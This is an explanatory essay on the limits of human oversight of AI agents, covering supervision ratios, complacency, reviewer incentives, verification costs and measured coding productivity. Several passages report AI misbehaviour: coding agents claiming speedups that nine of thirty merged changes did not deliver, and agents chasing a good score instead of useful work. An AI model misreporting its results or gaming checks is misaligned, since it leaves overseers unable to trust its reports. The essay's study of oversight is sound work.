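The floor represents consequential decisions for which nobody can easily try the options and compare the results first. In Farach's example, a newsroom uses AI to write everyday items, but a human editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

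The model carries over easily to AI agents because the share c plays the same role as attention demand, and 1/c the same role as fan-out. Suppose each agent takes 5 minutes of the analyst's time in every 25, and 2 of those 5 minutes go to decisions only she can make. Her floor is then 2/25, or 0.08, so no tool will let her supervise more than 12 agents. If she also has to check each result herself, that time counts toward the floor too.

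But Farach assumed the floors rather than measuring them, and writes that applying the model to AI agents would require a separate test. The assumption that the floor stays the same as AI improves is doubtful. An agent that works twice as fast may reach twice as many important decisions per hour, which would raise the floor for each agent. People might also trust a more capable agent to make some of those decisions itself, which would lower the floor. The model is therefore better evidence that a limit could exist than of what the limit is.

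### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies operate with many more machines per person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that on February 17, 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Regulators in China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule.

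Waymo's staff answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car sends a request when its driving system is uncertain, and the system can accept or reject the advice. The company reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

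The ratio is only roughly a fan-out, because it divides the whole fleet, including cars that are parked, charging or under repair, by the staff on duty. It also doesn't show how often cars request help or how long each request takes, so nobody outside the company can calculate the attention demand. Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven American companies in February 2026, and all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. The trucking company Aurora (2026) gave no number when asked for its policies on staffing ratios.

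*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes George Washington University research which found that, besides remote assistants, robotaxi fleets can also need people for field response, maintenance, cleaning and customer support. A related 2024 study estimated that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, which is a large reduction but much smaller than one would expect from 43 vehicles per person. The estimate comes from a model and depends on its staffing assumptions.

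A ratio also doesn't measure the quality of the help. The senator's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject such advice.

An average ratio can also hide what happens when many vehicles need help at once. If a power cut knocked out a city's traffic lights, hundreds of cars might need help within minutes, and a staff sized for normal demand would fall far behind. Aurora says that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This keeps a queue from becoming dangerous, but the truck isn't delivering anything while it waits.

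Office agents are unlikely to reach 43 per person in the same way. A robotaxi needs help only in occasional odd situations, and nobody has to review the route after the passenger arrives. The analyst's agents may ask her nothing, but each report still needs 15 minutes of checking.

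## How the balance shifts as agents become more capable

If the analyst's agent makes fewer mistakes, she spends less time on repairs, and at some point she can stop checking every report. In the earlier example, a 15-minute check catches 80% of errors, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Each report then takes her 54 minutes on average if the agent gets 80% of reports right, and 28 minutes if it gets 95% right. At 98%, skipping the routine check saves her time, and the average falls to 17 minutes.

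People give more capable agents longer tasks, and longer results take more time to check and have more places for errors. If an agent goes from making a mistake on one page in 100 to one page in 200, but its reports grow from 10 pages to 100, the share of reports with at least one mistake rises from about 10% to 39%.

The remaining errors can also be harder to find. An agent may stop making arithmetic mistakes long before it learns which sales the company counts. Suppose it halves its error rate from 10% to 5%, but eliminates only errors the analyst would have caught. She now catches 60% of errors instead of 80%, and the average time per report falls from 37 minutes to 34. If her catch rate had stayed at 80%, the average would have fallen to 28 minutes.

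Some of the new work may also be too hard for her to judge. If the agent adds a statistical forecast and she has never made one, a colleague has to check it, and the colleague's time adds to the coordination cost.

### The 70% threshold for alarms

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis is the usual source for the claim that automation needs a reliability of about 70% to be worth having. They combined 20 studies of diagnostic aids, such as alarms, which tell a person whether something is wrong. Below about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it. A related paper, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...*, puts the threshold at around 75%, so the figure is approximate. It adds that people often keep relying on an aid below the threshold, when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than they are, people do better with it than alone, but worse than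 if they always followed it.

The 75% threshold doesn't carry over to agents, partly because an alarm only has to distinguish between two possibilities. If both are equally common, random guessing is right half the time, so 75% accuracy is only halfway between guessing and perfection. A sales report can be wrong in thousands of ways, so an agent couldn't get three out of four reports right by guessing.

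An alarm also differs from an agent in that it frees some of a person's attention for another task, while an agent takes over the task itself. The break-even reliability for an agent therefore depends on how long the task takes by hand and how long the result takes to check. It was one third in the first sales report example, 76% in another and about 27% with GDPval's times, so an agent that is 70% reliable could save a lot of time on one task and waste it on another.

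### When the AI helps and when it does better alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) derives two thresholds for an AI that gives advice. Above the lower one, a person decides better with the AI than without it, and above the higher one, the AI does better alone than the person does with its help.

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as next quarter's sales, and also sees an AI's estimate. Both estimates draw on a common pool of clues, and a more capable AI uses more of them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who knew exactly how the two estimates were related could allow for the shared clues, and the AI's advice would never hurt. But the researchers assume that people treat the estimates as independent and so count the shared clues twice.

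An AI's agreement can mislead someone who mistakes it for an independent opinion. In a medical example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is about 6.5%. If both do, using separate evidence, it is 83%. But if the AI has merely repeated the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who thinks the AI judged independently will believe it is 83%.

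The model measures information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own information and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term with λ is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the first and third lines shows that the AI helps if τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H). If the person has less than half of the AI's clues, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. Setting the second and third lines equal gives the higher threshold. The table shows both thresholds when τ₀ and τ_H are 1, so an AI with a capability of 1 is as well informed as the person.

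| Overlap | AI starts to help at | AI alone does better from |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any capability | 2.56 |
| 50% | any capability | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% or more | never the best option | 1.00 |

As the overlap grows, the range in which the person and the AI do best together shrinks from both ends. In this example, it disappears when the overlap reaches 75%. At that level or above, the person should work alone until the AI is better informed, and then leave the estimate to the AI.

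Amin and colleagues also show that the overlap stays about the same as long as a better AI draws more clues from the same pool. Each new model then moves further along the same row of the table and eventually passes the higher threshold. Access to new information can change the row, because an agent that can read delivery records the analyst never sees has more to add. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss.

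The higher threshold exists only because people misuse the advice. A person who used it perfectly would always add something, though perhaps too little to be worth her time. The model doesn't include time, and it covers only advice on a single estimate, which is much simpler than a finished report. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real work to future research, so nobody can look up where a given job falls in the table.

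### Attention fades when errors are rare

Someone who has found no mistakes in an agent's last fifty reports will probably read the next one less carefully. Researchers call this automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. An analyst who answers email while her agent works is in this situation. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites the review as evidence that people rely too heavily on imperfect decision aids, missing problems the aid didn't flag and following its advice when it is wrong.

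Complacency can cancel the benefit of a better agent. In the example where the error rate fell from 10% to 5%, the analyst's check caught 60% of the remaining errors. If she becomes complacent and catches only 40%, each report takes her 39 minutes on average, longer than before the agent improved.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with help from an AI. According to Collins's blog post about the study, *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and didn't improve over time. Those with a weaker AI, which was 75% accurate, were more alert and critical, and got better at working with it. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is better, so the combined result can be worse. A weaker AI is the better choice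 only if people's extra attention improves the results more than a better AI would. Once an AI is good enough, following it blindly gives better results than correcting a poor one.

People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants made less effort when the AI was confident, which is sensible if its confidence is accurate. But they gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement.

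Qi and Wang analyse what happens when people misjudge an AI's capability. In their model, a worker with limited time can either put more effort into each project or complete more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because she can safely spend less effort on each project. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range of capability a better AI lowers total output. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

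The same paradox can occur with the sales reports, where a more accurate agent can make each report take longer. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time and the analyst believes it is right 90% of the time. She checks its work, and each report takes 54 minutes on average. A new version is right 90% of the time, but she now believes it is right 97% of the time and stops checking. The average rises to 65 minutes. If a later version is right 95% of the time, the average falls to 35 minutes even without checks, so the loss in this example is temporary.

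Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should design for the overseer's attention, with deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help people regain a sense of what the agent is doing, training to recognise fatigue, and rotation of supervisors. These measures add to the coordination cost because they take time, including the time a colleague taking over a shift needs to catch up on the work. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which careless oversight could reinforce the behaviour that people failed to notice, since developers commonly train models on human feedback.

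### Paying someone to look for rare errors

Even a person who could stay alert may have little reason to. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Bastani and Cachon argue that the rarer an AI's errors are, the more an employer has to pay to get someone to look for them. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

In the model, the AI gets a share ε of its outputs wrong. The worker chooses an effort e, which costs her c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is therefore right with probability 1 − ε(1 − q(e)). The employer sees only whether the output is right, not how carefully the worker checked it. If the pay is R for each correct output, the worker chooses the effort that maximises

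R · [1 − ε(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

The supervisor adds effort until R · ε · q′(e) = c′(e), where R is her pay for catching an error, ε is the error rate, q′(e) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is the cost to her of that extra effort. To keep her effort the same, R has to be proportional to 1/ε, so if errors become ten times rarer, her pay for catching each one has to be ten times higher.

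Suppose a check takes $10 worth of the worker's effort and catches 80% of errors. If the error rate is ε, the check raises her chance of being paid by 0.8ε, so she does it only if R, the payment for a correct report, is at least 12.50/ε dollars. That is $125 at an error rate of 10% and $1,250 at 1%, and the company pays it for almost every report because almost all are correct. If a missed error loses the company $5,000 and the error rate is 1%, the check prevents an average loss of $40 for $10 of effort. The company would benefit from the check, but it can't afford to pay $1,250 per correct report to get it done.

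Companies may then delay adopting the AI, let it work alone and accept the failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The problem may be less severe with other forms of pay. Yin and colleagues prove that pay must rise as the error rate ε falls under any scheme based only on accuracy, but for a worker who doesn't mind risk, their general lower bound on pay grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this bound triples, while the simple bonus rises a hundredfold. They don't show that any real scheme gets close to the bound.

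The model also assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If the company could fine the worker $1,250 for a wrong report, the threat would motivate her just as well, and she would rarely have to pay. For a salaried analyst, the risk of losing her job over a serious mistake works a little like a fine. If the company can see whether she did the check, it can pay her for that, though a log of opened files doesn't prove that she read them carefully. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding observable checking makes it less likely that AI lowers the quality of work.

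Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in the AI's output in a small share of tasks and pay the worker a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of reports contain a planted error, a bonus of $250 is enough in the example, and the company pays an average of $10 per report, however reliable the agent is. Someone still has to prepare the errors and make sure none stays in a real report. If the planted errors look different from the agent's own mistakes, workers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Yin and colleagues tested the method on survey and protein data, but with simulated workers who behaved as the model assumes.

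An AI with predictable weaknesses is also easier to supervise. If the overall error rate is 1% but all the errors occur in the 5% of reports that include a new store, the analyst needs to check only those reports. One in five of them contains an error, so even the simple bonus falls to $62.50. Knowledge at Wharton recommends an AI specialised in this way over one that is equally reliable at everything.

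A better AI can also lower quality when the worker isn't good at checking its work. In a numerical example from Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75% of the time, the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Delegating without checking therefore loses her 1.4 units on average. If doing the task herself takes 1 unit of effort, she does it herself, because the effort is less than the loss. When the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7 units, so she delegates and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This effect disappears once the AI is as good as the worker.

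### Automating gets cheaper faster than verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They describe two curves. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. The growing difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify is what they call the measurability gap. It divides work into four zones:

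| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The sales report's arithmetic belongs in the safe industrial zone. A market analysis that draws on thousands of documents could fall into the runaway risk zone, because an agent can write it in an hour but nobody has time to read the documents. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push companies to use such work without verifying it. The company keeps the savings, while much of the harm from hidden errors falls on others.

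They also think the gap explains why the first AI products to succeed were those whose output people could judge in seconds, such as a chat answer, a picture or a few lines of code. This is weak evidence for their theory, because early models weren't capable of much else. In software, the gap is already a practical concern. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company's capacity to review code doesn't grow when its agents produce more of it.

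The number of people who can verify agents' work may even shrink. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which agents take over the routine work that beginners used to learn from, so fewer beginners become experts. Experienced people may speed up this decline by recording what they know as training data for AI.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) has a formula for how much work people would have to do themselves to keep their skill:

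share of cases = g / (f · ε + g)

Here ε is the AI's failure rate, f is how quickly people's skill grows when they deal with a failure, and g is how quickly it fades when they leave cases to the AI. If f is ten times g, people have to work a third of the cases themselves when the AI fails 20% of the time, 83% when it fails 2% of the time, and 99% when it fails 0.1% of the time. In radiology, by the paper's calculation, doctors would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, and a hospital that did this would lose most of the AI's benefit.

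These shares are high because the formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. But someone who writes a report by hand learns from it even if the agent would have got it right, a possibility the paper also considers. If people learn a tenth as much from a case the AI would get right as from one it would get wrong, the shares in the example fall to 26%, 46% and 50%, and never rise above 50% however reliable the AI becomes. The numbers are invented, but the result seems to depend heavily on how much people learn from routine work.

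The claim that verification stays expensive is also too general. A computer checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than half an hour because the requirement was short and exact. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect investment in tools, training and reliable reference data to make verification easier. Their theory is most convincing for work whose requirements nobody can write down completely, such as work that depends on the company's unwritten rules about sales.

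Companies may also verify too much. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who buy both AI capacity and verification, which discourages agents from chasing a good score instead of doing useful work. If the firms share no common risk and their AI capacity stays fixed, owners can buy more verification than is best for society, and everyone would gain if they all cut it slightly. With a common risk, verification also makes losses less likely. In the model, it still helps to move a little money from AI capacity to verification, because useful output stays about the same and agents waste less of the remaining capacity.

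### When less checking is the right choice

Whether the analyst should worry about checking less depends on how serious a missed error would be. The table shows how many minutes her 15-minute check saves on average, assuming it catches 80% of errors and a repair takes 60 minutes. The check is worthwhile when it saves more than 15 minutes.

| Agent's error rate | Missed error wastes 600 minutes | Missed error wastes 6,000 minutes | Missed error wastes 60,000 minutes |
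|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 475 | 4,795 |
| 1% | 4 | 48 | 480 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 5 | 48 |

If a missed error wastes 600 minutes and the agent makes one in 100 reports, checking every report wastes the supervisor's time when each check takes more than six minutes. In that case, the company loses nothing overall if she becomes complacent, and it has no reason to pay anyone to stay alert. An employer who still requires a human check is paying for reassurance. But if people give a more reliable agent more important work, errors can become ten times rarer while each does ten times as much damage, so the value of a check hardly changes.

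Capable systems can also do part of the checking. Suppose the agent makes an error in 1% of reports, a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, and an automatic check catches 90% of the errors. Only 0.1% of the reports that reach the analyst then contain an error, so her own check saves just 5 minutes per report on average and she can stop doing it. This works only if the automatic check finds the errors that matter. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, as can happen when an agent writes its own tests. If it does, the analyst will trust a wrong report more than she would have without the automatic check.

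The analyst could also let the agent decide which reports need her attention, but then its stated confidence has to match how often it is right. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that this match becomes harder to confirm as errors become rarer. If errors are ten times rarer, an auditor needs about 100 times as many randomly sampled cases with known answers to keep the same precision relative to the error rate, or about ten times as many if the auditor can choose which cases to test. Wang also proves that, in the worst case, an AI judge without known answers can't tell whether the agent is overconfident, because an overconfident system and an accurate one can give exactly the same answers. The proof doesn't consider that a capable judge can sometimes work out the right answer itself.

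The hardest case is in the table's bottom right corner, where errors are rare but extremely damaging. A check there saves 48 minutes, over three times what it takes, but the analyst will find an error in only one of about 1,250 reports. To be worthwhile, her check has to catch at least 25% of errors. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people blocked only 14% of the dangerous commands. Research described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that people check more when checking takes less effort or when they can see the consequences of a mistake, although nearly all the evidence it draws on is older than today's long-running agents. If the catch rate still stays below 25%, the human check takes more time than it saves, even though the stakes are high. The company would do better to limit what the agent can do or make its actions easy to undo.

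## Measured effects in software development

Software development has the best measurements of whether AI saves people more time than it takes up, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record every change. Findings range from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to developers changing more than eight times as many lines of code. The results differ partly because models improved and partly because researchers measured different things.

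### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

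Each developer listed tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, developers couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into more pieces or writing longer code. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

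Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts expected even larger savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

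To find out how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more. Reviewing and cleaning up took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. Together, that is about 16 minutes of a 119-minute task, close to the 19 minutes that AI added, not counting the time spent writing prompts.

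Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found support for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it slowed them down.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said that AI did worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code.
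- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as why an odd line had to stay for the sake of older data.

The effect of familiarity fits the break-even formula, because an expert can do the task quickly alone and so has little time to save. One developer who was new to a tool, by contrast, estimated that the same kind of help had saved three hours.

The evidence was unclear on nine other explanations, including waiting times and a lack of practice with Cursor. It weighed against the remaining six, such as outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. Comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence because there were only 16 developers. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, so a person might reasonably prefer it even when it is slower.

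The result applies to experts working on mature projects with early-2025 AI. Its more lasting lesson is that people can use a tool for dozens of hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

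| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR still thinks that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, and that the trial underestimates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept random assignment.

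Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes her 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI reduces her total from 38 hours to 20. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

A reanalysis of the data, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), points in the same direction. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These estimates are weak evidence about the tasks nobody submitted, where the gain could be much larger.

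Another problem was that developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on another task while it runs, and 10 minutes checking the result. If she could have done the agent's task herself in 45 minutes, using the agent would take a third longer but save more than half of her own working time. Developers found it hard to decide whether to report the elapsed time or their working time. The problem gets worse as a developer runs more agents at once.

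METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these difficulties. All participants had AI and worked on the same task, making a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and counted only active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

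People's own estimates of AI's value have meanwhile kept rising. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

### More code than finished software

Large studies usually count pull requests instead of hours. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging the request adds it to the project.

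In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared early adopters with a forecast of what they would have done without the agents, based on engineers who used neither tool. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than forecast (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. All of them already had other AI tools, so the 24% covers only what the new agents added.

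Engineers also merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more. Part of this difference is probably because a week with few meetings leaves more time both for using agents and for merging code. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools. They acknowledge that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers, and that their count may miss reductions in quality.

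*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and measured several stages of production. The study compared people who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that only complete the code a developer is typing and for agents that work alongside the developer.

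| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adopters may have been about to start a busy period anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. A similar increase could explain some of the smaller effects in the table, but not the pattern of shrinking gains.

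They attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as testing, reviewing and deciding what to release. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between incoming code and human effort is about 0.25. This is close to zero, the value at which the two would be needed in fixed proportions and extra code would be useless without extra human effort.

Users haven't obviously benefited from the additional software. Before agents became common, developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month, compared with about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover them.

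Inside companies, agents also increase finished work less than they increase code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms with data up to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, almost the same as at Microsoft. But the number of completed work items, which firms count once the code is in use, didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The work items don't seem to have become larger, judging by predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

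### Who reviews the agents' code

Chen and Stratton trace the lost gain to code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it is merged. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. An agent can therefore save its user time while adding to someone else's coordination work.

Suppose four developers each need four hours to write a change, and a fifth person reviews each change in one hour. The team finishes 40 changes in a 40-hour week. Agents then halve the writing time, but the changes are harder to read and take an hour and a half to review. The developers can now write 80 changes a week, but the reviewer can handle only about 27, so the team finishes a third less than before. If all five people shared the writing and reviewing, they could finish 57. How much a team gains therefore depends heavily on whether it can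 shift the time saved on writing to reviewing.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million agent pull requests a month as of June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, a company that sells analytics to software teams, which compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. When AI use was highest, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged with no review.

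Before-and-after comparisons can make a general trend look like an effect of agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened in projects without agents. The developers also tested somewhat more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes. Even when reviews are faster, a change can take longer to get through review, because it may wait days for a colleague to spend ten minutes on it.

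How often people review agents' code depends on the project. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for humans' pull requests. The median time to merge agents' pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours. Projects seemed to review according to risk, skipping 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes.

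Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, sampled 2,019 pull requests by heavy users of Claude Code from the summer of 2026. The developers had merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) similarly found that a single person usually oversees an agent's work, even in larger projects. Colleagues don't hold up these developers' work, but there is also no second reader to catch what the first one missed.

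Companies are also giving agents some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, according to *Who Approved This?* (2026).

### Defects that merging does not reveal

Studies of defects are fewer and smaller. LeadDev describes a University of Chicago study in which companies that made Cursor's agent the default merged 39% more pull requests, without a significant rise in the share that developers soon reverted. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so this result is reassuring about obvious failures but not about errors that go unnoticed.

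*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running 30 merged changes in which an agent claimed to have made a program faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen changed how the program behaved on inputs that nobody had tested. The sample is small and covers one difficult kind of task, but all 30 changes would count as successes in a study that measures success by merged pull requests.

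Reviewers reject many of the changes that agents propose. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), projects merged 54.4% of agents' pull requests for speeding up software, compared with 73.3% of people's. Microsoft's team for .NET, a platform for building software, merged 535 of the 878 pull requests that a coding agent opened in the platform's core code over ten months. People also spend time on the rejected pull requests, and a count of merged changes leaves out that time.

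### When a better model disappears

On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Access returned on July 1. Hua used the interruption to test whether developers get more work done with a better model, comparing 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used only Opus 4.8. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability.

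Access to Fable 5 made little difference. It raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers opened about five pull requests a day before, during and after the suspension. Five other model upgrades in 2026 didn't raise the merge rate either.

The merge rate had little room to rise because developers already merged over 90% of their pull requests, usually on their own authority. The comparison is also weakened because only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 after access returned. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. In METR's pilot, by contrast, participants could always make the script faster, so a better model could produce a measurable improvement. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that a better agent saves little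 time unless people give it harder work.

### What the laboratories count

AI companies report much larger numbers. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But Anthropic also estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, far less than its share of the code.

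An outside estimate of the effect on research is smaller still. METR examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reporting that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

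The figures of forty-five times the code and twice the pace of progress can both be right, because they have different starting points and doubling the pace may require far more than twice the research. But the amount of code is clearly a poor guide to progress. It is most useful for a project like the rewrite of Bun, where the old program defines what the new one has to do.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure the human time spent on it. A change adds the same amount to Anthropic's 90% whether an engineer spent an hour specifying and checking it or accepted it at a glance. That time is hard to estimate by comparing studies. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies measure even the time a task takes in so many ways that usually only the direction of their results can be compared.

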